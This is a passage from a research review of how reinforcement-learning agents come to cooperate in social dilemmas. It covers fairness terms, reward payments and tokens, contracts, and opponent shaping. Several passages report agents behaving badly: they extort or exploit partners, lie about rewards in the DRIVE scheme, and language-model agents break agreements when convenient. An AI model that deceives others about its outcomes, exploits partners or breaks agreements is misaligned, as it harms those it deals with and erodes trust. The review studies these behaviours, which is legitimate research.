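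The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4, so defecting always gains D in a single round. But each agent could see its own last move and those of its four neighbours. When two agents play repeatedly, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is above (T − R)/(R − P), which here equals D. The discount factor was 0.99, so cooperation can be stable for a pair when exploration is rare. Nobody has proved that the same holds on the grid, where an agent has to treat all four neighbours alike and can't punish just one.

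Weng and Lee varied how much agents explored by acting randomly during training, then gradually reduced this exploration. They measured cooperation afterwards with learning switched off and the same low level of randomness in every test. At D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high after mild exploration but fell steadily as exploration increased. This result, averaged over 30 training runs, held for up to 2,500 agents. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that began with wholly random actions still learned to cooperate as exploration fell. Reducing exploration over time is evidently not always enough to produce cooperation.

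Weng and Lee attribute this to the network having to learn from observations whose meaning changes. Four cooperating neighbours may reflect stable cooperation at one stage of training and chance at another, but the network receives the same input in both cases. To test this explanation, they added the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed to the input. With both additions, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. With the exploration level alone, cooperation fell below the original level when exploration was high.

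Weng and Lee also split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the range of payoffs in which agents cooperated shrank at first but partly recovered at high levels. They take this as evidence that sharing one network caused the collapse. However, the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the researchers had to set the cutoff for a collapse at 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network. Sharing a network may therefore have helped agents cooperate but made their cooperation more sensitive to exploration. This would fit Bertrand and colleagues' result for self-play, where the players also shared one set of estimates.

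## Fairness terms and payments between agents, and what happens when payoffs change

Sharing a reward makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions earned. A designer can instead let each agent keep its own reward and add a term that depends on how well the other agents are doing, or let the agents pay or fine each other.

### Penalties for inequality

Many people dislike unequal results, sometimes even when they come out ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this preference into learning agents with a formula from behavioural economics. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

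Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0), summing over the other agents j

Here r is an agent's ordinary reward, α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Suppose three agents earn 10, 6 and 2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The middle agent is 4 behind one partner and 4 ahead of the other, so its reward for learning is 6 − 0.5 × 4/2 − 0.2 × 4/2 = 4.6.

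In a one-choice Prisoner's Dilemma, the two penalties have opposite effects on cooperation. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent that exploits its partner receives 4 − 4β, so greed disappears once β, the penalty for being ahead, exceeds 1/4, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The exploited partner receives −4α, so α, the penalty for being behind, increases fear. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, cooperating is better if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Increasing α to 5 raises that threshold to about 95%. A penalty for being behind is therefore useful only if the agent can do something about being behind.

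Hughes and colleagues found that a fairness term can lead agents to cooperate in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, played in groups of five. Any agent could fine another, which took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. This is a different game from the plant-picking Harvest that Peysakhovich and Lerer built. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

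Self-interested learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead solved the problem, with two of the five agents cleaning consistently and the group earning far more. The penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only slightly, but a single agent with the penalty for being behind was enough to protect the apples, because that agent fined others that took too many.

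Hughes and colleagues attribute this to what each game requires. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its lead fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. Fining another agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Harvest requires restraint, and a fine discourages overharvesting at the moment it happens. When the researchers delayed the added penalties, the benefit disappeared, so the penalties evidently work by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later.

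Both solutions have drawbacks. In Harvest, fines used up much of the group's gains. In Cleanup, the solution worked only when most agents had the penalty for being ahead, and the researchers describe such agents as quite exploitable. In a separate test, these agents gave their own apples to a partner who had none, even though this could only lower their ordinary reward.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Such a small β can matter in Cleanup because the penalty reduces the agent's reward at every step while it is ahead, although it would not change the agent's choice in the one-choice Prisoner's Dilemma above.

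Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the others' earnings with concern for equality. For two agents, their basic formula is

u = [a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own earnings, and lower values of ρ favour equality more strongly. With a = 1/2 and ρ = −1, earnings of 5 each are worth 5 to the agent, while earnings of 8 and 2 are worth only 3.2, although the total is the same. The agents applied this to future returns, not past rewards. They earned more in total than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and divided it more equally.

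### Estimating what the others earn

All these agents needed to know each other's rewards, which competing owners have little reason to disclose. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents estimate those rewards instead. Each agent learns a model of its own reward from experience, then applies the model to what it sees happen to the others. If an agent has received a reward of 1 for eating an apple, it assumes that another agent that eats an apple also gets 1.

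They tested several ways of using these estimates with five agents in Cleanup, and trained each of the chosen designs eight more times after tuning. Agents that knew the others' true rewards and added a share of them to their own collected the most apples, about 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates collected about 12% fewer apples, but shared both the apples and the cleaning about equally.

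These agents also collected more apples than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues think true rewards can mislead here, because an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents with true rewards stopped eating, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty.

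However, the estimate-based agents also looked ahead, while the agents with true rewards did not. Each estimate-based agent judged another's prospects by the reward it would itself expect in that position, which makes a cleaner seem less badly off. The better result may therefore come from looking ahead rather than from using estimates.

The look-ahead harmed cooperation when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map. Cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding the look-ahead to agents that knew the true rewards ruined their cooperation too. Agents kept cooperating under the restricted view in a different design, which left their rewards unchanged and used the estimates only to adjust how much credit each action received.

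The method also assumes that agents have the same preferences. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, agents that estimated each other's rewards still divided their returns more evenly than agents given the true rewards. But the two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. Although the estimating agents didn't see each other's rewards, they received each other's observations and actions during training, which rival owners may be equally unwilling to share.

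### Learning to pay a partner

An agent that benefits from a partner's work could also pay for it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for such payments with a game called Escape Room. In its smallest version, one of two agents must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10. The agent that pulls the lever gains nothing from doing so, so self-interested learners never earn anything.

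The obvious solution, an extra action that lets agents reward each other, worked in only some runs. A payment changes the partner's behaviour only after the partner has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, evaluates an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode. The giver therefore learns from the immediate loss of reward but not from the later benefit.

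Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has each agent learn how to pay separately from how to act. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each one's payment network takes in its own observation and the others' actions, and pays each of the others an amount between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Every agent updates its policy using its ordinary rewards plus the payments it received.
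3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to increase its own ordinary return in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made.

To make that adjustment, the agent multiplies the effect a larger payment would have had on its partner's policy by the effect that policy change would have had on its own return. In Escape Room, a larger payment for pulling the lever makes the partner more likely to pull it, which makes the payer more likely to get out.

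LIO agents came close to the best possible joint return, which is 9 with two players and 8 in a three-player version where two agents have to pull the lever. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The collector initially gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later in training it began to reward misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had stopped distinguishing misses from successful cleaning.

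An agent that can pay others can also use the payments to exploit them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when one LIO agent played an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate while it defected, for a joint return of about −3 a round. The ordinary learner's reward from the game was then −3, worse than the −2 it would have got from mutual defection.

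Whether this is unfair depends on what the payments are. In LIO, the cost of paying affects how an agent learns to pay but isn't deducted from the reward its policy learns from, so a payment creates new reward instead of transferring it. The partner might be fairly compensated if the payments were real money, but if they exist only in the training signal, the partner's owner loses. Yang and colleagues note that recipients cannot refuse a payment, and leave open how to prevent this kind of misuse.

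### A token that the partner can reject

Payments in LIO are never negative, so agents cannot use them to punish. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) added a way to punish, called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. After each step, an agent checks whether its situation has held steady or improved, either by comparing its latest reward with its average so far or by using the error term from value learning, which also accounts for future prospects. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends each neighbour a token worth a fixed amount x.

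Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It sends back a reward of x if its situation has also held steady or improved, and a penalty of x if not. An agent that does well at a partner's expense therefore sends the partner a token and receives a penalty in return.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each receive a token and a positive reply, so each gets R + 2x. When one agent defects, the exploited partner keeps the token, for a total of S + x, and the defector gets T − x. Mutual defectors still get P. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does if

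x ≥ P − S and x ≥ (T − R)/3

With the payoffs above (−1, −3, 0 and −2), the token must be worth at least 1. At exactly 1, cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. Phan and colleagues report significantly more cooperation in three social dilemmas than earlier payment schemes achieved.

### Rewards that change size during training

A token that has to be at least a certain size can become too small if the payoffs grow. Real rewards may well change like this, because sensors wear out, demand rises or people giving feedback become stricter. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, by Altmann, Phan and colleagues, tested how such changes affect cooperation. The test changed only the size of the rewards, whereas Zhao and colleagues had changed who received the reward partway through training.

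The researchers trained agents for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each, ran every method 20 times in each setting, and altered all agents' rewards according to one of four schedules:

- **Linear increase:** rewards rose steadily to five times their original size.
- **Exponential decay:** rewards shrank to about 2% of their original size.
- **Steps:** rewards were ten times larger from the start and rose by another multiple of the original every 1,000 epochs.
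- **Damped waves:** rewards fell almost to zero and recovered repeatedly, with lower peaks each time, and the researchers also added 0.001 to every reward.

The agents played four games. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The second and third were versions of Coin for two and four agents, in which an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. The fourth was a 12-agent version of Harvest in which agents could temporarily put each other out of action instead of imposing fines. Cooperation meant both agents cooperating in the same round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, picking up coins of one's own colour in Coin, and leaving apples for later in Harvest.

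The researchers compared their own method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), with LIO, MATE with a token of 1, and inequity aversion. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in both Coin games and in Harvest. When rewards changed, MATE's cooperation fell significantly in every case except Harvest with the linear increase, and sometimes it fell below that of ordinary learners. LIO maintained its cooperation in four-agent Coin but cooperated less in the other games. The first three schedules had little effect on DRIVE. The waves caused occasional dips in its cooperation, but it recovered quickly.

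### Why DRIVE kept working

DRIVE replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. If an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its neighbours the reward it just received. A neighbour replies with its own average reward for the current epoch minus that number. The first agent adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a partner that keeps cooperating. The defector reports its reward of 0. The partner subtracts this from its own average reward of −3 and replies with the difference, −3. The reply is added to the defector's reward and subtracted from the partner's, so the defector ends up with 0 − 3 = −3 and the partner with −3 + 3 = 0. This swaps the temptation and sucker payoffs. If both agents cooperate or both defect, their rewards are equal, so they reply with zero and nothing changes.

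The next table gives the reward an agent learns from, first with the original payoffs and then with all of them multiplied by ten.

| Agent and partner | Original | MATE, token of 1 | DRIVE | Original × 10 | MATE, token of 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −30 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −3 | −2 | 0 | −30 | −29 | 0 |
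| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

With the original payoffs, a MATE agent facing a cooperator gets 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. After the increase, it gets −8 for cooperating and still gets −1 for defecting, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The token would now have to be worth 10. DRIVE's adjustment grows with the payoffs, so cooperating remains better whatever the partner does.

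The swap is complete only if the exploitation lasts. Under the formula, a defector that reports its reward always ends up with its partner's average. If the two have been cooperating, this average is −1, so a first defection earns about as much as cooperating would have. Defecting becomes worse than cooperating only as repeated defection lowers the partner's average. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large penalty.

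The token threshold also explains much of what happened to MATE. The researchers give average payoffs for two-agent versions of the other games. Putting these payoffs into the two conditions shows how far rewards can grow before a token of 1 is too small.

| Game | Smallest sufficient token at original payoffs | Largest increase that a token of 1 can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | none |
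| Coin | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Harvest | about 0.2 | about 5 times |

The linear schedule ended at five times the original rewards, and MATE withstood it only in Harvest. Steps of ten times or more exceed the limit in every game. The match between the limits and the results may be partly luck, since the Harvest figures come from two agents and the experiment had twelve.

But this can't explain why MATE also failed when rewards shrank, since the token should then have been more than large enough. Perhaps a token much larger than the rewards makes almost any situation look like an improvement. An exploited agent would then accept the token and reply with a reward instead of fining the defector.

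LIO has a similar limit. Its agents could pay at most 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To make cooperation worthwhile, a payment has to exceed both T − R and P − S, which are each 1 with the original rewards and 10 if the rewards grow tenfold. In principle, LIO can learn to pay more when rewards grow, but only up to 3.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment barely tested how inequity aversion handles changing rewards. It used α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values from Hughes and colleagues, but greed disappears in this game only if β exceeds 1/3. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change that threshold, because it multiplies the rewards and the gaps between them equally. The agents failed to cooperate both before and after rescaling because β was too low.

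### What the test leaves open

The changes did not affect ordinary learners because the researchers normalised returns in each epoch, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore did not change the learning signal. Payment schemes are vulnerable because they add a fixed token before normalisation. Scaling the token to the size of an agent's recent rewards would be a simple remedy, but the comparison includes only a fixed token of 1.

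Other work makes the tokens adjustable. *MEDIATE* (2024) extends MATE so that nobody has to set the token in advance. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) lets agents share their signals of improvement and penalise themselves when results are unequal. In a test with four agents, it learned faster than MATE.

The experiment also barely tested shifting rewards, as opposed to rescaling them. The only shift was the 0.001 in the wave schedule. In theory, a shift should do no harm in these games because their episodes have a fixed length.

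More importantly, the changes made the payoffs larger or smaller but never altered their order, except at moments in the wave schedule when all rewards were close to zero. The agents faced the same dilemma throughout. If the order did change, DRIVE could be harmful. Suppose the payoff for mutual defection in the example rises from −2 to −0.5. Both agents would then do better if they both defected than if they both cooperated for −1 each. After DRIVE's swap, however, an agent facing a cooperator still gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting, and one facing a defector gets 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. Each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so DRIVE would keep both cooperating when they no longer should.

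### False and missing reports

DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully. In a pair, a defector avoids the penalty and keeps the full temptation payoff if it doesn't report its reward or if the exploited partner doesn't reply. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent gains no stable advantage because it misses the benefits of the exchange. But in their own account of the two-player case, a silent defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3, while the defector would get only −1 from honest cooperation.

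Larger groups are more robust because a defector's penalty depends on its most exploited neighbour, so one truthful reply is enough to penalise it even if the others stay silent. But the defector still has to report its own reward first. The researchers acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that both defects and stays silent.

An agent can potentially gain more by lying in its reply than by staying silent. Suppose two cooperators each earn −1, but one claims that its average is −5. The liar replies −5 − (−1) = −4, which lowers its partner's reward to −5 and raises its own to 3. Such lies would matter a great deal if the adjustments were real payments between companies.

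In principle, other agents' reports can expose a lie. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) shows that a scheme can make false reports unprofitable by scoring each agent's report against its peers' reports. This requires that all agents report at the same time, that the score affects each agent's payoff enough, and that the peers' reports contain evidence about whether the agent is telling the truth. This is a mathematical result about designed schemes. Someone all the agents' owners accept would have to run the scoring.

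### Contracts between rivals

All the agents in these experiments had the same designer, who could build in whatever rewards produced cooperation, whereas rival companies would each choose their own agent's rewards. In a Stag Hunt, an owner may benefit from giving its own agent some concern for its partner, as Peysakhovich and Lerer found. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner would prefer that the penalties apply only to the rival's agent while its own keeps defecting. Even if both companies agreed to use DRIVE, each would earn more by secretly removing it.

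A binding contract avoids this problem because it changes what the agents actually receive, and each owner can leave its agent entirely self-interested. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions, and the contract becomes binding if the others accept it.

The paper's example is the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the contract requires an agent that defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. The defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3. Cooperating is now better whether the other agent cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). Both agents should accept the contract, because otherwise they would both defect and get −2 each. DRIVE's swap amounts to the same kind of payment, but of 3 instead of 1.5 and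 without anyone to enforce it.

The paper proves that if agents can see the full state of the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which agents would act in their own interest even in situations that never arise yields the highest possible total reward. In simulations with two, four and eight agents, learners given suitable contracts also reached cooperative outcomes.

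A high total can still be divided unfairly, because the agent that proposes the contract can claim most of the gain. In the example, the partner would get −2 without a contract, so it has reason to accept anything slightly better. The best joint total is −2, so such a deal leaves the proposer with almost 0. The researchers also designed the available contracts by hand, which would be much harder in a complicated setting where nobody knows in advance which actions will cause harm.

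Contracts can also become outdated. If all payoffs grow tenfold, a fixed payment of 1.5 is far too small, as is a MATE token of 1. The parties would have to tie the payment to the size of the payoffs or renegotiate.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also favors reward transfers over agreements that dictate actions, which are harder to specify and enforce. But even with a transfer, someone must establish what happened and collect the payment.

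Recent work with language models shows why enforcement matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents bargained over resources they needed to reach a goal on a board. Some contracts were converted into computer code, while others stayed in ordinary language and needed interpretation. Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

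In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents chose whether to keep their agreements, and they broke them when it was convenient. Telling the agents not to break agreements, or giving them reasons to care about future dealings, reduced violations, but the agents often gained substantially less from the deal. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives, since the agents' owners may also profit from a broken contract.

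## Agents that anticipate how their partners adapt

Payments and contracts need someone to enforce them, but an agent can discourage defection by itself if it cooperates only with partners that cooperate. An independent learner may unlearn this strategy, however, because it treats its partner's policy as fixed and does not account for how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns.

### The effect that independent learners miss

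Take the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so that R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x if its partner cooperated in the last round, and never if the partner defected. The partner cooperates in a share y of rounds and changes y only between games, when it learns. Over a long game the agent cooperates in a share xy of rounds, so the average rewards per round are

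V₁ = 2y − xy for the agent

V₂ = 2xy − y for the partner

If x is above one half, the partner earns more by cooperating more, so it learns to raise y. But an independent learner in the agent's place treats y as fixed. Returning favours then only reduces its reward, so it lowers x. Once x falls below one half, the partner earns more by cooperating less, and both end up defecting. The agent loses reward only after the partner has learned to cooperate less, and the agent's learning rule doesn't connect that loss to the change in x.

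Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a rule that makes this connection. Their method, LOLA, predicts the partner's next learning step and improves the agent's policy against the partner as it will be after that step. In the example, the rule is

change in x = δ [ ∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y) ]

δ and η are the step sizes of the agent and its partner. The first term in the brackets represents ordinary learning and is how much the agent gains from a higher x if y stays the same. The second term multiplies the agent's gain from a higher y by the amount that a higher x strengthens the partner's incentive to raise y. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, the first term is −0.5 and the second is η × 1.3 × 2 = 2.6η. Their sum is positive if η is above about 0.19, and the agent then learns to return more favours instead of fewer.

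Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned Tit-for-Tat, with a measured probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary learners. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners drift away from Tit-for-Tat, but LOLA's second term gives an agent a reason to keep retaliating, because retaliation changes what its partner learns next.

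An agent also benefited from switching to LOLA when its partner didn't switch. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than the −1.99 that two ordinary learners earned in the same test. A more elaborate agent that expected its partner to use LOLA gained no advantage from that expectation when paired with a LOLA agent.

The main drawback of LOLA is that the basic version needs direct access to the partner's policy parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to allow. In the Coin game, where agents should leave coins of the other's colour, about 80% of the coins picked up by LOLA agents with this access were their own colour. When the agents had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

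LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

### Extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's learning can do so unfairly. In the example, the partner gains by cooperating whenever x is above one half, so the agent can return far fewer favours than it receives. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can enforce a fixed, unfair relation between the two scores whatever the other does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines extortion strategies as those that guarantee a player a surplus larger than its partner's by a fixed percentage. A player's surplus is what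 it earns above the payoff for mutual defection.

Suppose x = 5/7. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 2 − 5/7 = 9/7 (about 1.29) a round and the partner earns 10/7 − 1 = 3/7 (about 0.43). If the partner cooperates only half the time, both figures halve, so the agent still earns three times as much. The partner's best response is to cooperate in every round, because it earns nothing if it never cooperates and 0.43 a round if it always does. Under Tit-for-Tat (x = 1), each would earn 1 a round.

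*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that agents discover such strategies on their own. In one experiment, an agent played 20 games of ten rounds against an ordinary learner, which updated its policy after every game. The agent could remember earlier games and learned from its reward over the whole series. Any effect it had on the partner's learning therefore changed its later rewards, so it didn't need access to the partner's parameters. It encouraged its partner to cooperate in the early games and exploited it in the later ones. In a simpler version where the researchers could calculate returns exactly, the learned policies closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

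### When two extortioners meet

Two extortioners do badly against each other, so each has a reason to become more generous. Suppose both use x = 5/7 and begin by cooperating. Each returns only some of the other's favours, so cooperation soon dies out, and each earns an expected total of only 3.5. If one raises its x to 1, it earns 5 and the other earns 8. If the other then does the same, they cooperate throughout and earn 100 each over 100 rounds. In this example, an agent gains by raising its own x whenever its partner's x is above one half. An extortioner's x must also be above one half to leave its partner anything to gain.

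The simulations in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* followed this pattern. Agents that had learned to extort ordinary learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Mixed groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents updated their policies only after a whole series of games, so in groups of their own kind they never saw a partner learn during a series and could not discover that they could influence its learning. The ordinary learners were necessary because they made extortion rewarding, and extortion led the learning-aware agents out of defection.

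The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates its actual partner taking ordinary learning steps. After a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, so the agent learns both to shape its partner and to respond to its partner's demands. After 20 steps, the simulated partner no longer resembles the real one, and both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

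Results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, but pairs of learning-aware agents divided it more evenly. The exploited learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods tested, because the river stayed cleaner and the agents attacked each other less. So extortion can leave a partner better off than mutual defection, though worse off than fair cooperation.

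### One kind of agent in both roles

Dividing a population into fast, short-sighted learners and slow, far-sighted ones is rather artificial. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether a single kind of agent could fill both roles. Their proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. An agent that trains with varied partners learns to work out what its current partner is like and adapt to it within a game.
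2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, just as an ordinary learner is.
3. Agents that learn to extort each other push each other towards cooperation.

In the first step, agents adapt through in-context learning: their behaviour changes with what they have seen in the current game, while their networks' weights stay the same. The weights change more slowly, through training between games. An agent can therefore be both a fast learner that others exploit and a slow learner that discovers, over many games, how to exploit others.

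The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents maximised only their own rewards and were not told which kind of partner they faced.

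An agent whose partners use random strategies has good reason to investigate them before cooperating. If a partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating benefits the agent in the long run only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. Only one in eight random strategies of this kind would meet that condition. An agent that always cooperated would do badly against the rest, while one that always defected would miss the benefits of cooperating with the few that do meet it.

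Weis and colleagues used A2C, a standard actor–critic method, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. A PPI agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions with the best simulated results. Both kinds of agent had a recurrent network that carried information through the game. Both algorithms converged to cooperation over ten random seeds each.

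### Removing the varied partners

Two further experiments, known as ablations because they remove one part of a design at a time, ended in mutual defection with both algorithms.

In the first comparison, each agent received, at the start of a game, either the five probabilities of its partner's fixed strategy or a marker showing that its partner was another learner. It no longer had to find out how its partner behaved, so it could adapt to the fixed strategies without learning to adapt to other learners. In the second, the researchers removed the fixed strategies and trained the agents only against each other. For PPI, they also pretrained the network on random sequences of actions instead of games, so two things changed at once. A2C had no pretraining and also defected, so removing the fixed strategies is the more likely cause of the defection.

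Weis and colleagues also tested the three steps separately. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to find a good response within a game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion and earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, they trained pairs of extortioners against each other. The PPI pairs became cooperative, but some A2C pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection.

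The researchers attribute these relapses to unstable training. The agents may instead have lost the ability to adapt once they stopped meeting varied partners. That would fit the second ablation and explain why A2C cooperated more reliably in the mixed group.

The agents in the main experiment learned to cooperate from individual rewards alone, without reward sharing, fairness terms or payments. But the designers still had to choose the training partners, even though they didn't change the rewards. When agents have different owners, each owner would have to train its agent with a suitable mix of partners. An owner who did this alone would risk having its agent exploited, as the frozen agent in the second step was exploitable because it had learned to adapt. The experiment used an even split between learners and fixed strategies, so it also doesn't show how many varied partners are enough.

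The game was small, with two players, two actions and an exact record of every move. It had a fixed length, which in theory gives agents a reason to defect in the last round, then in the one before, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough that their small networks behave much as they would in an endless game. More capable networks might learn to count the rounds. Language models already adapt in context and train on varied material, so the researchers think the same process could work for them, but they didn't test any in this experiment.

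### Learning how to learn

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the learning rule itself in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, starts each series of matches with a random policy, and a trained network updates it after every match. The network's inputs include the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves, but not the partner's rewards, policy or learning rule.

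In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the ordinary learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%. When the researchers replayed each series with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The changes in DUOS's behaviour must therefore have caused the ordinary learner to cooperate. Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

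DUOS learned to cooperate with itself under a shared reward, so these results don't show that individual rewards alone can lead to both extortion and cooperation. Four in ten training series were self-play, and in those the researchers credited both copies with the average of their two returns. The method also failed to shape partners in the Coin game, where its rule was almost identical to that of an ordinary learning method.

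### Putting oneself in the partner's place

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, model how a partner will act instead of how it will learn. The agent learns to predict the partner's response to each of its possible actions. It then values an action from both sides, using its own value estimates with the roles swapped:

Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

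In a single round with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and α = 1, if the agent predicts cooperation, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If it predicts defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates either way.

The environment's rewards stay the same, and the agent never sees its partner's rewards. But it gives weight to an estimate of its partner's return, which makes it more like Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents than a self-interested agent. It is also just as easy to exploit. Against an ordinary learner trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, it earned 0.7 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma while its partner earned 3.7.

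To prevent this, Morri and colleagues added a second policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperating. The designers wrote this switching rule, so the agent's reciprocity doesn't emerge from training, although the partner's cooperation does.

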